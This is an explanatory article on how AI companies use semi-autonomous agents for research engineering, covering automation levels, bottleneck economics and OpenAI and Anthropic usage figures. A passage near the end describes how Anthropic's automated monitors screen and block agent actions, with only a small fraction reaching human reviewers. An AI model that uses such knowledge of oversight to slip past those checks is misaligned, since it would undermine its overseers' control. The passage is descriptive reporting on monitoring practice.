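# How AI researchers use agents of limited autonomy for engineering work and for research ideas

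## What does AI research consist of, and what is an agent of limited autonomy?

Artificial intelligence research and development (AI R&D) is the scientific and engineering work of building and improving AI systems. Most of it now concerns large language models, which are programs that learn from huge quantities of text to predict the next word and can then answer questions and write prose and code. An agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools, such as a terminal and a file editor, and chooses its next step based on the result of the last one. Its autonomy is limited when a person sets the task, can step in while the agent works, and accepts or rejects the result. Since about 2025, AI researchers have handed a growing part of their programming, debugging and monitoring to agents, and they also ask agents to suggest and rank research ideas.

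Definitions of AI research differ. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop hosted by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, counts only work that improves the capabilities of AI systems, including the design of better chips. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) also counts research on safety and security. The wider definition is more practical here because a safety researcher who wants to know whether a model deceives its users writes code, runs experiments and reads results in much the same way as a colleague who wants to make the model faster.

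The simplest way to divide AI research is by job title. According to Toner and colleagues, research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which ideas deserve resources. Research engineers write the code for an experiment, monitor it for crashes, fix bugs, make programs more efficient and assemble datasets. In practice the two roles overlap. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, separates "engineering" from "research" in nearly the same way.

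Two categories are too few to show where an agent helps. Economists who study automation usually work from O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 US jobs task by task. But the first task in its entry for computer research scientists is "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could cover almost any part of the job. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, proposes a more detailed list for AI research in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). It groups more than sixty tasks into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate.

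### A small project in six phases

Suppose a researcher at an AI company wants to change a language model's attention layers, the parts in which each token (a word or a piece of one) draws on the tokens before it. In a text of 8,000 tokens, each token can draw on all the earlier ones, so each layer computes about 32 million pairs. Limiting each token to the nearest 1,000 would reduce that to about 7.5 million. The model would take less compute to train, but it might miss connections between distant parts of a long document. The researcher needs to find out whether the change helps.

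The first phase is deciding whether to investigate a question. *Research acceleration* (2026), in which OpenAI sorts its own researchers' use of agents by Epoch's phases, describes this phase as deciding what to work on, what to continue and where to allocate resources. These resources are people's time and compute, the processing power of specialised chips, which researchers often count in chip-hours. Compute is scarce even at rich companies, and an experiment on attention uses chips that another team wanted for something else.

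The researcher then designs an experiment to test the hunch, using two small models that differ only in their attention layers. The baseline model keeps the ordinary layers, and the other has the shortened ones. Both train on the same text in the same order for the same number of steps. The researcher also decides in advance what would count as success, for instance a training time at least 10% shorter with no measurable drop in quality. The researcher cannot tell from the count of pairs whether the change will meet that standard, because attention accounts for only part of a model's computation, and a fourfold saving there may reduce the total only slightly.

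The researcher then writes the new version of the attention function in the company's codebase, the body of source code that its teams share. The codebase may run to a million lines, and other code in it depends on the attention function. The researcher keeps the old version available behind a switch, adds tests, and assembles a set of long documents, on which the change is most likely to hurt performance. Small mistakes at this stage can make the results misleading. For example, if the new code accidentally gives the model access to the next token, which it is supposed to predict, its scores will be much too high.

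Running the experiment begins with a training run. The program shows the model a batch of text, measures how badly it predicted each next token (an error called the loss), adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats the process many thousands of times. A small model may need hours, and the largest need months. During or after training, the model is evaluated on a fixed set of questions or tasks, and a program scores it. While a run is under way, a chip can fail, a disk can fill up, or the loss can rise sharply. Epoch AI splits this phase into monitoring runs, keeping the large clusters of machines working, and keeping the models that serve the public stable. The attention project mostly involves monitoring. A small run requires only a glance at a curve, but a large one, as Chan and colleagues point out, requires rules of thumb and repairs during the run.

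Suppose the new model trains 14% faster and ends with a loss of 2.92, against 2.91 for the baseline. In the analyze phase, the researcher works out whether that gap means anything. Two runs of the same code can end with slightly different losses because they started from different random numbers, so the researcher trains both models again with new starting values. If runs of the same code differ by 0.02, a gap of 0.01 is no evidence that the new model is worse. The researcher also checks the long documents separately, because the average loss can hide a failure on them.

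In the last of the six phases, communicate, the researcher writes up the result, other people question it, and somebody decides whether to try the change on a bigger model, which leads back to the first phase. Real projects are less orderly. A bug found during analysis sends the researcher back to the code, and a crash in the first hour can expose a flaw in the design. OpenAI says that much of this work aims to get an improvement into one of its core models, and that a failure at any step can hold up the entire loop.

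Other researchers divide the process differently. An earlier interview study, Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, also identified six kinds of work, but its six were creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analyzing results, communicating, and studying what others have done. It has no separate category for coding or choosing priorities. Chan and colleagues use four stages and put writing and debugging code under designing experiments. Debugging therefore counts as "design" in one scheme and "build" in another, so a statement such as "agents do most of the design work" means little unless the reader knows which scheme it uses. Epoch AI also considered sorting tasks by the stage of a model's development, from its first training on raw text to its release, but rejected this partly because "writing code for experiments" would have appeared at every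 stage.

### How an agent works

Suppose the run with the new attention layers crashes after 200 steps, and the researcher asks an agent to find out why. The language model at the agent's core produces only text. Some of that text is commands, such as an instruction to open the log of the failed run, and an ordinary program around the model carries them out and returns the results. The model reads the log, finds an error message about mismatched sizes, and issues the next command, perhaps to open the file named in the message. It edits a line, runs a short test, reads that the test failed in a new way, and edits again. The loop ends when the model reports that it has finished, when it reaches a limit on rounds or cost, or when the person interrupts. The request, the log, the files and the failed attempts are all in the context, the text that the model can take in at one time. The context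 has a fixed size, and a long job fills it. The surrounding program then has to drop or summarise older material, and a detail from the first hour, such as a remark that nobody should change the baseline, can be lost.

What the agent can do depends as much on its tools as on the model. With only a file editor, it can write code but cannot check that the code works. A terminal lets it run tests. Access to a company's computing cluster lets it start training runs, so its mistakes can waste compute.

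Agents do more of the work themselves than two older tools, autocomplete and chatbots. Autocomplete proposes the rest of a line or the next few lines in a programmer's editor, and the programmer accepts or ignores the proposal, but it doesn't run any code. A chatbot can write a whole function on request, but the researcher may have to paste it into a file, run it, and copy the error message back into the chat. An agent does these steps itself, so it can correct many of its own errors before anyone sees them, but it can also go a long way in a wrong direction before anyone notices.

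The shift took about three years. In 2023 a researcher typically asked a chatbot for a short piece of code and copied it into their own work. Anthropic reports that its models began to edit entire files and run code within the company in 2025, and that its agents now delegate hours of work to other agents. In 2026 it has become common to work with several agents at once. A growing number of OpenAI's researchers run four or more at the same time, counting the subagents that an agent starts for parts of its task. By mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for each day of human labour, whereas before June it had used less agent time than human labour. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were running at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Both companies measured these figures themselves,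 and running time is a poor measure of how much useful work the agents did.

### Six levels of automation

"Using an agent" can thus mean anything from asking a quick question to handing over a week of unsupervised work. To tell these cases apart, Epoch AI rates each task in its list from 0 to 5 by how much of it current AI does. The levels look like this for the attention project.

| Level | What AI does, in Epoch AI's scheme | In the attention project |
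|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | Nothing of value | The team settles in a meeting whether the project gets any compute |
| 1, marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing; the way of working stays the same | The researcher asks a chatbot what a library function returns |
| 2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task; the person mostly drives and reviews everything | An agent writes the tests and the plotting script; the researcher writes the attention code and checks every line |
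| 3, collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction; the person makes the calls and joins the pieces | An agent writes the new attention function, then the script that starts the runs, each on a separate instruction; the researcher picks the window size and fits the parts together |
| 4, leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request; the person supervises, corrects and approves | Asked whether the change saves time without costing quality, an agent writes the code, starts both runs, repairs a crash and drafts the results; the researcher corrects the baseline once and signs off |
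| 5, autonomous | Works end to end with little or no human involvement | An agent notices that attention takes up too much training time, devises a change, tests it and puts it into the next model |

"Limited autonomy" here means levels 2 to 4, because a person delegates hardly anything below that range and nobody directs the work above it. At level 2 the researcher reads every line, while at level 4 the researcher may read little more than the final table and a summary of how the agent got there. The "automated research intern", a goal OpenAI says it reached in September 2026, falls within this range because the term means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

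A level describes a task, so the same agent can work at different levels on the same afternoon. It may lead the search for the cause of a crash and have no part in choosing the next project. The level also doesn't show how open the assignment was. Anthropic compares openness to the stages of a career. A new employee is told to fix a broken export button, a more experienced one has to investigate why a network slows down under heavy load, and the most senior people work out what the team should build next quarter. An agent that fixes the button and one that finds out why the network is slow, each from a one-line request, both "lead", but the second has to find its own method.

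Epoch AI's researchers call the ratings "quite subjective" and would like better methods, such as benchmarks inside the companies. Levels 3 and 4 are especially hard to tell apart. If the researcher in the example had corrected the agent four times instead of once, one rater might still call it supervision while another called it close direction. The numbers are also ranks, not quantities, so an average of 2.5 across sixty tasks would be hard to interpret. A count of tasks at level 4 would not show what share of working time those tasks take.

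The list of tasks is also a first attempt. Epoch AI's researchers compiled it from earlier literature and brainstorming, and they invite corrections. It appeared in a newsletter whose pieces, Epoch AI notes, give only their authors' views. The researchers tried to split any task whose parts AI might take over at very different times, but they concede that the right level of detail is debatable and that the list may become outdated. For instance, agents may not need to write memos to each other, and future systems might make progress in ways that don't resemble a human research project. Sooner than that, Chan and colleagues expect people to spend more of their time verifying that agents designed and ran experiments correctly, which would add work to the list even as agents took over other tasks.

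Companies adopted the draft scheme within three months. OpenAI used the phases to classify what its researchers' agents produce. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a set of figures for regular publication. One of them uses the levels, under the names AL0 to AL5, and places 26% of the company's AI R&D at level 4 as of August 2026. Mint reports that the company arrived at this figure by examining its own work records, including internal Slack messages.

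## Why does software engineering limit the pace of AI research?

AI researchers spend far more time writing and fixing code than coming up with ideas. Owen's *Automation of AI R&D* (2024) is one of the first detailed accounts of this, and is the full report on the interviews behind Epoch AI's earlier list of six kinds of work. Owen interviewed eight researchers and engineers for an hour each. All of them had published at leading machine-learning conferences or had similar experience, and four had helped to develop large language models at leading companies or in open-source projects. Three worked, or had recently worked, at large AI companies, two belonged to open-source groups, two were graduate students, and one was at a start-up.

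Each participant described a typical working day, said which tasks AI might take over within five years, and judged two proposed tests for agents. Owen then did a thematic analysis, marking the themes that recurred across the answers and counting how many people raised each one. This method is good for finding where researchers disagree but poor for measuring working time, since nobody kept a log and the eight participants, some of whom Owen already knew, may not be typical.

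Six of the eight researchers stressed that planning and choosing hypotheses are vital. One said the choice of topic sets the direction of everything that follows. But these decisions took little dedicated time, as far as Owen could separate them from reading and designing experiments. All eight described coding and debugging as both important and slow. One had spent at least a month implementing versions of sparse attention, the kind of change tested in the attention project. Another said a complex training method needs about five rounds of debugging, and estimated that debugging takes roughly 70% of coding time, counting everything after the code first fails.

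Owen sorted the tasks by how easily AI might take them over, going by what the participants had said.

| Task | What it includes | Automation, as seen in 2024 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype engineering | Writing the first working version of an experiment | Easier | Coding assistants were likely to keep improving |
| Debugging | Reproducing an error, finding its cause, fixing it | Easier | A fix is easy to check, and help with simple errors already saves time |
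| Monitoring training runs | Reading logs, spotting faults in the cluster | Easier | The work is repetitive, though it may need high reliability |
| Detailed planning | Turning an idea into a plan of experiments | Unclear | Participants disagreed about how formulaic it is |
| Performance engineering | Changing working code so that it runs faster or uses less memory | Unclear | Opinions differed on whether AI reasons well enough |
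| Organising distributed training | Allocating compute, running one job across many chips | Unclear | Models' training data leave out many of the details |
| High-level planning | Choosing a research direction | Harder | It needs deep reasoning and new ideas |
| Analysing results | Working out whether the results support the hypothesis | Harder | It needs reasoning about new situations, with few mistakes |

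The participants disagreed much more about how soon any of this would happen. Two expected AI to help with routine programming over the next five years but to do little for research. One of them called 20–50% an optimistic upper limit for the productivity gain from coding assistants. Four expected assistants to keep improving without taking over many whole tasks. The remaining two expected agents to write code and run experiments from a researcher's plain-language description. Judging by how they spent their time, this could cover half or more of their work.

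Two years later, the two most optimistic participants look closest to right. By the companies' own accounts, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic already carry out well-defined research tasks from a high-level request, which most of the participants did not expect even by 2029. The 20–50% limit also looks too low. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite a survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a figure of about 4 times that Anthropic published with one of its models. They warn that such self-reports are hard to interpret. A gain of 1.4 times would also still be within the old limit. All eight participants expected automation to begin with implementation while people went on choosing the hypotheses, and so far they have been right.

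### From an idea to a result

A researcher can't learn whether an idea works until someone has implemented it, fixed the bugs, run it at a large enough scale and interpreted the results correctly. Suppose a researcher can spend 1,200 hours a year on engineering, and each idea takes 60 hours. The researcher can then test 20 ideas a year, whether there are 30 candidates or 300. Better candidates would make those tests more valuable, but the researcher could only run more tests if each one took less engineering time.

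The hours an idea will take are also hard to predict, because finding the cause of a single bug can take several small experiments. One of Owen's participants described the steps when a model saved by an outside library fails to load. The researcher first tries it on a single machine and compares the training with a result known to be correct, then adds one complication at a time until the fault returns.

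Bad engineering can also make an experiment worthless. When an experiment fails, the researcher has to decide whether the idea or the code was wrong. One participant questioned whether to believe an agent that reports that a new architecture does not work, since the agent's code may be faulty. Bugs that stop a program are at least easy to notice. Another participant worried more about code that runs without errors but produces wrong numbers, and thought that help with bugs of this kind would be "infinitely more useful". The same participant doubted that delegating the coding would help much, because researchers learn what their results mean partly by writing the code.

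### How much a project gains from faster engineering

Making engineering five times faster does not make a project five times faster, because the rest of the work takes as long as before. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, gives the size of the gain. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and everything else stays the same, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

For example, if engineering takes 60 hours of a 100-hour project, doing it five times faster cuts those 60 hours to 12. The other 40 hours don't change, so the project takes 52 hours and is about 1.9 times faster. Doing the engineering ten times faster would save only another six hours. Even if it took no time at all, the project would be only 2.5 times faster.

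The result depends heavily on engineering's share of the project. These figures are again illustrative.

| Engineering's share of the project | Speed-up if engineering is 5 times faster | Speed-up if engineering is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 2.8 | 5 |

Nobody has measured the true share well. Owen asked participants what would change if an agent could carry out a well-defined experiment, such as putting sparse attention into an existing model and testing it. Five of the eight thought this would speed up research significantly, and one of them said it would automate 60% of their time. The other three saw little benefit, and one of them put the saving at "hours or days in a multi-month project". If the saving were three days in a project of 65 working days, even an agent that worked instantly would make the project only about 5% faster. Both estimates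 may have been right for the participants' own work. One participant also warned Owen that hours are an imperfect guide, since the effect of automating them could differ greatly between research tasks.

Amdahl's law also assumes that the steps happen one after another and that nobody does other work in the meantime. In the 100-hour project, 20 of the 40 remaining hours might be spent waiting for a training run to finish, and the researcher can use that time for a different project. The researcher's own work per project then falls from 80 hours to 32, enough to complete 2.5 times as many projects, although each one still takes 52 hours from start to finish. The gain could also be smaller than the formula predicts, because someone has to review the extra code. Running 2.5 times as many projects also takes 2.5 times as much compute, which the researcher may not get.

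### Why companies have not simply hired more engineers

Some sceptics doubt that engineering is a bottleneck. They argue that leading AI companies have billions of dollars and could have hired enough programmers if a shortage were holding back their research. On this view, all the straightforward engineering already gets done promptly, so agents can add little.

But a company stops hiring when the next engineer would add less than he or she costs, even though more engineering may still be useful. Agents make that extra engineering cheaper. The economics in Cunningham and colleagues allows a rough estimate of what extra labour is worth. If a company divides its budget efficiently, increasing an input by 1% raises research effort by 1% times that input's share of its spending. They cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, so 10% more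 labour would give roughly 3% more research effort. This assumes that companies know what their spending achieves, which is doubtful in such a young industry, but it doesn't suggest that they already have all the labour they can use.

Their hiring also suggests this. Cunningham and colleagues cite Epoch AI's estimate that total staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. The figure includes salespeople and managers, so it is only weak evidence about engineers.

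Money also can't buy everything that an agent might provide. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland point out that AI companies "effectively can't pay more to get faster or much better employees". Ten engineers can't finish a piece of code in a tenth of the time one would take, and they have to coordinate. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, published *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), in which an interviewed researcher described how people create work for one another by reviewing each other's code, until adding engineers slows a project down. For their own estimates, Greenblatt and Lifland assume that growing from 800 to 4,000 employees roughly triples the effect, and that a company would have to grow to 200,000 to triple it again.

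They also offer a thought experiment for people who think that more labour would make little difference. A hypothetical company has the same total compute as a leading AI company, but only a week to use it instead of a year, a fifth of the staff, and nobody better than today's median researcher. Greenblatt guesses that the leading company would need at most about five weeks to make the same progress. Anyone who agrees that the hypothetical company would be badly handicapped should expect a company with faster and better workers to have a large advantage over today's companies.

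They acknowledge that the comparison could fail. Cutting a wheat field's water to a hundredth would greatly reduce its yield, but multiplying the water by a hundred would barely increase it. Greenblatt doubts that AI research happens to be at such a point, because the compute used for it has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 and progress has continued throughout. The thought experiment, whose numbers are all guesses, gives a reason to doubt that companies have run out of uses for engineering, but it cannot show how much they would gain from more of it.

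### When compute is the limit

A shortage of chips is harder to dismiss. Even the fastest engineer has to wait for an experiment to run. According to one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs took the other 10%. If those chips are always busy, writing more code only adds to the experiments waiting to run.

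In March 2024, Forethought asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies how much faster progress would be with 900 times as much labour. In this scenario, 30 digital copies replace each employee and each copy thinks 30 times as fast as a person, while the supply of compute for experiments grows only at its usual rate. Most of the five said that the time experiments take to run would be the main constraint, and one said that a backlog of experiments already existed. Forethought summarises their estimates as progress between 2 and 20 times faster, though the individual answers ranged slightly wider. The most cautious researcher expected three years of progress to take two years, a speed-up of 1.5, while the most confident expected sixty years of progress in three.

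All of these estimates are above zero but far below 900, partly because experiments differ in size. The researchers said that coding time usually limits small experiments more than chips do, so faster coding would allow many more of them. Large experiments are limited by compute, and engineering matters less for them, even when it comes to bugs, because teams test the code at a small scale first.

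Better engineering can also save compute, since a run with a subtle mistake wastes the compute it uses. Forethought asked five researchers how much faster experiments would go if none had bugs. Two expected gains of 5% and 30%, and the other three gave figures between 1.5 and 5 times. They disagreed partly about what counts as a bug. One wanted to include experiments that run perfectly but answer a misguided question, and avoiding those depends more on good judgement than on good code.

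Engineering would matter much more if many small experiments could replace a large one, but often they cannot. One researcher gave the example of training on human ratings, which may do nothing for a small early model such as GPT-2 but work well on its larger successor, GPT-3. Others in the industry report that many ideas do well in small experiments but stop working in large ones. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites such reports and adds that the extent to which compute holds back frontier research "is not publicly established".

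Forethought found its five interviewees through its own professional contacts, and considers their views most typical of researchers who expect fast progress. The interviews also took place before coding agents were in common use. Still, a later interview study had similar findings. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), compute came up as a limiting factor in 11 interviews and data in 5.

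### Can labour replace compute?

How tightly compute limits research depends on how well people's work can replace it. If another day of thought lets a researcher pick one good experiment and skip five poor ones, labour and compute are substitutes. If every idea needs a certain amount of chip time, however clever the researcher is, they are complements, and a company that keeps hiring researchers without adding compute will soon have some who can't test their ideas.

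Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily compute can replace labour. If wages rise by 10% relative to the price of compute, an elasticity of 2 means that companies use about 20% more compute per worker. An elasticity of 0 means that they do not change the mix. Labour and compute count as substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and as complements if it is below 1.

With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weight on labour and compute, the standard economic formula reduces to Amdahl's law for a project that is half engineering, so unlimited labour could only double the pace of research. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates the limit for other values. One study of American manufacturing found an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital, and the same value in AI research would limit the pace to about 6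 times today's. An elasticity of about 0.83 would raise the limit to 32 times, and at 1 or more there would be no limit. A fairly small error in the elasticity can therefore change the forecast greatly.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute at AI companies. They collected data on wages, staff numbers, compute prices and compute use at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and looked at how compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. Their basic model gives an elasticity of 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. Their other model, which measures compute by the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, gives −0.10. This is statistically indistinguishable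 from zero, which makes labour and compute almost perfect complements.

A simplified example shows how the same purchases can support both answers. Suppose that the price of compute falls to a tenth while wages stay the same, and that companies respond by using 100 times as much compute per employee. A tenfold change in relative prices has then led to a hundredfold change in the ratio of compute to employees, so the elasticity is 2. Now suppose that the largest models have also grown 100-fold. An experiment near that size needs 100 times as much compute at a tenth of the price, so it costs ten times as much as before. Companies still run the same number of these experiments per employee despite the higher price, so the elasticity is 0. The right answer depends on whether researchers need compute of any kind or need experiments close to the size of the largest models.

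The data cannot show which of the two is right. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, and they concede that their second estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. Their basic estimate also drops from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculate the price of compute differently, which would make labour and compute weak complements. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote the 2026 economics paper, in which Cunningham and colleagues call these findings inconclusive.

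Large experiments may not be necessary for progress. Forethought points out that over the past ten years the biggest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. The world could therefore run fewer and fewer experiments near that size, and if progress in algorithms had depended on them, it should have slowed down. Forethought's best guess is that compute will limit progress somewhat, but that this limit will matter little until the amount of labour has grown many times over.

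More direct evidence comes from *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how much an agent can achieve with the compute available for its experiments. Anthropic's Opus 5.0 scored higher the more text it generated while reasoning about the experiments. In the most demanding of four settings, the agent had to keep working after starting an experiment until it had produced at least 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. The result covers one model on one set of tasks, but it suggests that extra thinking can replace some experimental compute.

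Agents can save researchers engineering time, but their extra thinking uses chips that could run experiments. In 2024, three of Owen's participants saw this as a practical obstacle and suggested that companies might prefer to spend spare compute on experiments rather than on agents. OpenAI has since moved a good deal of compute to agents. In July 2026, as Cunningham and colleagues note, the company reported that the share of its research compute used to run models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

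## Which research tasks do people hand to agents?

Researchers at the large AI companies mostly use agents to build and run experiments. Agents write and fix code, answer technical questions and monitor training runs, while people still choose most of what to study. The evidence comes mainly from OpenAI and Anthropic, which record how their employees use their products and have published some of the totals.

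Records have an advantage over surveys because people often misjudge what a tool does for them. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, cites a finding that people overestimated AI's effect on how long their tasks took by 40 percentage points on average. But records omit anything done without an agent, such as a decision a team makes over lunch, and the companies choose which records to publish.

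### How much OpenAI's researchers use agents

At the start of 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used coding agents only modestly. OpenAI reports that by mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of agent work a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 worth.

OpenAI calculates these sums by valuing its researchers' use at the prices it charges outside customers, so they are not what it actually spends. This makes it easy to add up work done by cheap and expensive models. At an illustrative average price of $10 per million tokens, $600 a day would mean 60 million tokens, far more text than anyone could read in a day. Much of that would be text the model reads rather than writes, since it processes its context again at every step.

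OpenAI's other total is 3.1 days of agent time for each day of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts this into 24.8 hours of agent time for every eight-hour human day, added up across all agents running in parallel. The figure describes the research organisation as a whole and may fit few of its members, because the heaviest users are far above the median. In a team of ten, nine people might each run one agent for eight hours while the tenth runs 22 agents for the same time, and the team would still average 3.1 days. OpenAI also counts everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

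According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, which covers the whole company, by December 2025 the average engineer there did most of their work with OpenAI's products through Codex, its coding agent. By mid-2026, 99% of the text these products generated for the average engineer came from Codex and 1% from ChatGPT. Legal, finance and recruiting staff began using Codex for most of their work around April 2026. By June, the top 1% of daily users regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work in a single day.

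A university group would find it hard to afford this. At list prices, $600 a day is about $12,000 per person for a month of 20 working days. Academic researchers may therefore delegate less or choose tasks more carefully, and the companies' figures are a poor guide to their habits.

### What the tokens go on

OpenAI sorted the agents' tokens into the six phases on Epoch AI's list. Every category grew between January and August 2026. Code for research and infrastructure, the largest category in January, grew further, and technical help and the monitoring of runs also rose noticeably. High-level planning remained a minimal share of the tokens.

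"Technical help" covers the small problems that take up much of a researcher's day. For example, a training job may fail to start because a setting on the cluster has changed, and the researcher asks an agent to find out which one.

Token counts measure how much agents write, which can differ greatly from how much their work matters. Suppose an agent checks the log of the attention experiment every ten minutes for a day and writes 300 tokens each time. Its 144 checks take 43,200 tokens and change nothing if the run is healthy. The researcher also asks the agent whether to test a window of 1,000 tokens or 500, and it answers in 200 tokens. The monitoring takes 216 times as many tokens as the advice, but the advice may determine whether the experiment is worth running.

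Planning's small share of the tokens therefore has more than one possible explanation. Researchers may seldom ask agents for advice on what to study, or they may ask often and get short answers. They may also plan in meetings, which generate no tokens. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, but the token counts alone cannot confirm this.

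OpenAI also has evidence that does not depend on tokens. Several of its teams used to hold office hours to help researchers with experiments that would not run. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team has stopped holding the sessions and uses the time to improve its systems. Researchers also post fewer new questions per day in one of the main internal channels where they ask other teams for technical support. As far as the company knows, the questions did not move to another channel where people answer them. Better infrastructure could explain some of the decline, since it would leave researchers with fewer problems, but the simplest explanation is that they now take many of these questions to an agent first.

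Something similar seems to have happened at Anthropic, and not everyone there welcomes it. One employee, whom Anthropic quotes anonymously, described office life as a "gift economy of small favors", such as helping a colleague get a script running. Asking Claude is faster and leaves nobody owing a favor, but the employee regards each request to Claude as "a lost bid for human collaboration".

Researchers at OpenAI are also running more experiments. In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since the company began tracking it in January 2025. The number rose along with Codex use, but OpenAI's compute also grew considerably over the same period, which would allow more experiments even without agents.

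### Who writes the code

Code is the easiest agent output to count. Anthropic reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its shared codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a first version of its coding agent, Claude Code.

The figure is the share of lines entering production, meaning code in regular use, that Anthropic can trace to Claude. The remainder includes some of Claude's lines that the tracing misses and files that other programs generate automatically, so people did not write all of it. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated Claude's share at 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are also counted. This wider definition may be more relevant to research, because much of the code for an experiment never reaches production.

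A rough calculation also suggests that 80% is too low. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of them, the other 20% would be 1.6 times the typical engineer's daily total in 2024. It seems unlikely that people type more code by hand now than they did before they had agents, and one employee reports having written none for about five months. Claude or another program probably wrote much of that 20%.

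Anthropic says that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR (2026), in an analysis of uplift among Anthropic's researchers, lists several reasons why new code may not be equivalent to old code, including verbosity. If an agent writes 40 lines where a person would write 20, eight times as many lines do only four times as much.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported in 2026 that AI generates half of Google's new code. Such a count may include autocomplete suggestions that a programmer accepted, as well as code that an agent wrote alone. The result depends on which lines a company includes, so Google's figure doesn't show that its programmers delegate less than Anthropic's. Both companies' figures also cover programmers who work on products and have little to do with AI research.

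The share of code that agents write also doesn't show what people would have written without them. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's API, the interface through which other companies' programs use its models, to a thousandth of its former level. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. Anthropic lists the fixes, along with exploratory tools and cleanup that teams had long put off, as work that would not have happened otherwise, so they did not replace four years of human work.

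Anthropic's engineers have also handed part of code review to Claude. An automated Claude reviewer checks proposed changes to the codebase for bugs and security flaws before the company merges them. People still direct and review the code, but Claude sometimes reviews it before they do.

### Anthropic's automation index

The Anthropic R&D Automation Index covers other parts of research as well as code. In August, 26% of the work it covers was at level 4 ("leads"), up from less than 1% in February. Mint reports that more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above in August and none was at level 5, so at least 64% was at level 3.

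When Claude "leads" work at level 4, a person still makes the request, supervises the work and approves the result. The headline of Ghaffary's Bloomberg report on the finding, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, could be misread to mean that Claude sets the direction for a quarter of the company's research.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes how Anthropic built the index. The company sampled its internal work records from July 2026 and listed about 15,000 tasks in model research and development. It grouped these into 542 categories at several levels of detail, with 378 at the finest level. Claude then investigated how people and agents carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels.

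The most obvious weakness is that Claude does most of the rating. A second model can catch the first's careless mistakes, but the two may share habits of judgement. Both also work from written records. If a researcher explains to a colleague in person why an approach will fail, then gives an agent a one-line instruction, the records may show only the instruction and the agent's long piece of work, making the agent's part look larger than it was. Repeating part of the exercise with human raters who had watched the work would show how much this matters.

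The meaning of "26% of the work" also depends on how the categories are weighted. With equal weights, 26% would be about 98 of the 378 finest categories, and a task that takes one person an hour a month would count as much as one that occupies a whole team. Because the list comes from July, it may also leave out tasks that mattered in February but had disappeared by then.

The agents may have improved more gradually than the jump from under 1% to 26% in six months suggests. Suppose raters assign level 4 when a person corrects the agent no more than once per task. If the usual number of corrections falls from two to one in a quarter of all categories, a quarter of the work moves up a level, although the agents have improved only a little. A small improvement could cause a similar jump at the next boundary, or progress could appear to stop for months while agents improve within a level.

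AI now does part of the work of supervising agents. At Anthropic, an automated monitor checks every action on the most-used internal platform before the agent carries it out. In August it reviewed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 actions. A second system reads transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review. People see only the 50 or so with the highest priority, according to Mint. Researchers also look at the work of agents they start themselves, but people could not inspect most of this activity.

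In the week of 13 to 20 July, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's total compute for AI R&D and about 12% of the compute for the R&D that AI carried out. By this measure, the agents' work was more focused on safety than the company's research as a whole, though one week is a small sample. IT之家 reports the company as saying that safety research usually needs less compute than training the largest models. Safety's share of people's effort can therefore be larger than its share of compute.

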